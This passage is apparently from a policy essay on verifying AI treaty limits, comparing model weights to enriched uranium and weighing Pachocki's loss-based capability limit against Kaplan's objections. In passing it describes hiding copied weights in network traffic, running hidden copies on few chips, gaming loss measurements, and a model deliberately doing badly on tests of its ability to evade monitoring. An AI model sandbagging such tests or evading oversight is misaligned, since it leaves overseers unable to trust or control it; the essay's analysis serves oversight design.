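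Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training so that a crash does not ruin the run. A developer that saved one every six hours during the earlier example's 25-day run would have about 100. A checkpoint from the tenth day may be of little use, but one from 90% of the way through is two and a half days from completion on the same chips. If only finished models counted, a company could stop training just before the end and keep a nearly finished model uncounted. That would be like leaving LEU out of Iran's stock because it was not yet weapon-grade. A late checkpoint should count as the finished model it would become. The MIRI draft comes close to this in one respect, since the technical body may ask for checkpoints from any run it monitors.

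A distilled model is harder to assign to a family. It learns from another model's outputs, so comparing the two files may not show that they are related. If a developer deleted the large model and kept the small one, it would keep much of the ability in a model that wasn't counted. Inspectors would have to test the small model and count it as a separate family if it was capable enough.

Internal models should count too, because releasing a model gives more people access to it without changing what it can do. A cap that covered only released models would reward companies for keeping their best models internal.

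Open weights are the one category where an exemption seems unavoidable. If each country's downloads counted as its holdings, most countries would exceed a low cap on the first day and could do nothing about it. The draft more sensibly tolerates the use of open weights and limits further training, though the problem of the 73 days still applies.

### Why deletion is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors check that what was in the store, plus what arrived, minus what left, equals what is there now. This works because a kilogram of uranium cannot be in two places, so the uranium Iran shipped to Russia in 2015 was no longer in Iran's stock.

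Unlike enriched uranium, a model can be copied. The 100-billion-parameter model has about 200 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each, which fit on a drive the size of a playing card. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, and the sender still has the original. Training the model took 8,000 H100s nearly 25 days.

An inspector can confirm that a file is the right one by comparing its hash (a short code computed from the whole file) with one recorded earlier, and can then watch the owner shred the drive. This proves that one copy is gone, but not that there was no backup in another building or on an employee's laptop. Uranium at least gives off radiation and takes up space, while a drive holding forbidden model weights looks like any other drive.

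Inspectors would do better to watch the weights from the start, maintaining for files what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If a model had never left one data centre, and the data centre could send out only one megabit a second, copying 200 gigabytes would take 18 and a half days, long enough for someone to notice. But a busy public service sends its customers much more data than that, so someone could hide the weights in the traffic. If monitoring lapsed, inspectors could never establish that nobody had copied the file in the meantime, whereas the IAEA can find and reweigh a cylinder of uranium after losing track of it.

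Deletion also matters less than it appears to. A developer that deleted its weights would still have its data and code and could train the model again in 25 days, though it would need a large registered cluster. A developer that hid a copy would need very few chips to run it. Three H100s have 240 gigabytes of memory, enough for the example model, and 16 could hold the weights of a model more than six times as large. The draft's 16-chip threshold would therefore help catch retraining but could easily miss someone running a hidden copy.

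Even so, chips limit what a hidden copy can do. Three chips can run the model for a few people, but not for millions of users or as thousands of automated researchers. A treaty could more reliably limit the scale of a forbidden model's use than prevent the file from existing.

Scher and colleagues conclude instead that development should stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well as training, with more invasive inspections. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That was a reasonable basis for exempting existing models then, but it is weaker in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wants companies to track how far AI is accelerating AI research.

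### Limiting what a model can do

Limits on chips and computation also weaken as training methods improve. The MIRI paper acknowledges this problem and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip threshold would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year and below 2 after two. This is why the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods. The Iran deal did not have this problem, because the amount of 3.67% uranium needed for one bomb does not change.

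Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit closer to ability itself on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare their models by how well they predict. The measure is perplexity. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

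loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Lower values of loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. The proposal uses pretraining loss, measured before reinforcement learning and on text the model did not train on.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published measurements were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity begin to emerge below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Small differences in the number can therefore accompany very large differences in what a model can do, and nobody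 could have predicted the abilities from the number.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended this proposal, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

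This limit would work like the Iran deal's enrichment ceiling, not its stockpile cap. It would restrict how capable any one model may be but not how many copies exist, so copies would not need to be counted. The number of copies and the chips to run them would still matter, just as the mass of uranium mattered even when it was enriched below 3.67%.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

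Loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's general measure of capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
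| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit between the last two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss.

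Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) helps show how this is possible. A more accurate model can have worse perplexity, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Suppose two models each choose between two words ten times. The first gives the right word a probability of 60% eight times and 40% twice, for an average loss of 0.59. The second gives it 99.9% nine times and 0.1% once, for an average loss of 0.69. The second model picks the right word more often but has the higher loss, so it would look safer under a limit on loss.

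Even honest figures are hard to compare between companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Part of the problem is units, as with UF6 mass and uranium mass. If one model divides a million-byte text into 250,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 225,000. If another divides the same text into 200,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.05, its total is 210,000. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte. Measuring every model per byte on the same secret text would make the figures comparable, but a company could still deliberately submit a poor version of its model.

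The third objection is that if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

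The first objection rules out a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Loss may also be a better guide than computation. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee speaking personally preferred loss because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. Kaplan's post contains evidence for that view. According to 凤凰网, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Those models would fall below the California and New York thresholds unless later training carried them over.

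Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine this tracking with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI.

These measures track the danger more closely than loss does, but they are harder to turn into a number that a rival would accept. A model that is good at evading monitoring might deliberately do badly on a test of that ability. A model that has only been pretrained has had less opportunity to learn to do this, which is a reason to keep loss as one measurement among several. Outside testers would need access to both the pretrained and finished versions of each model, including models that a company never releases.
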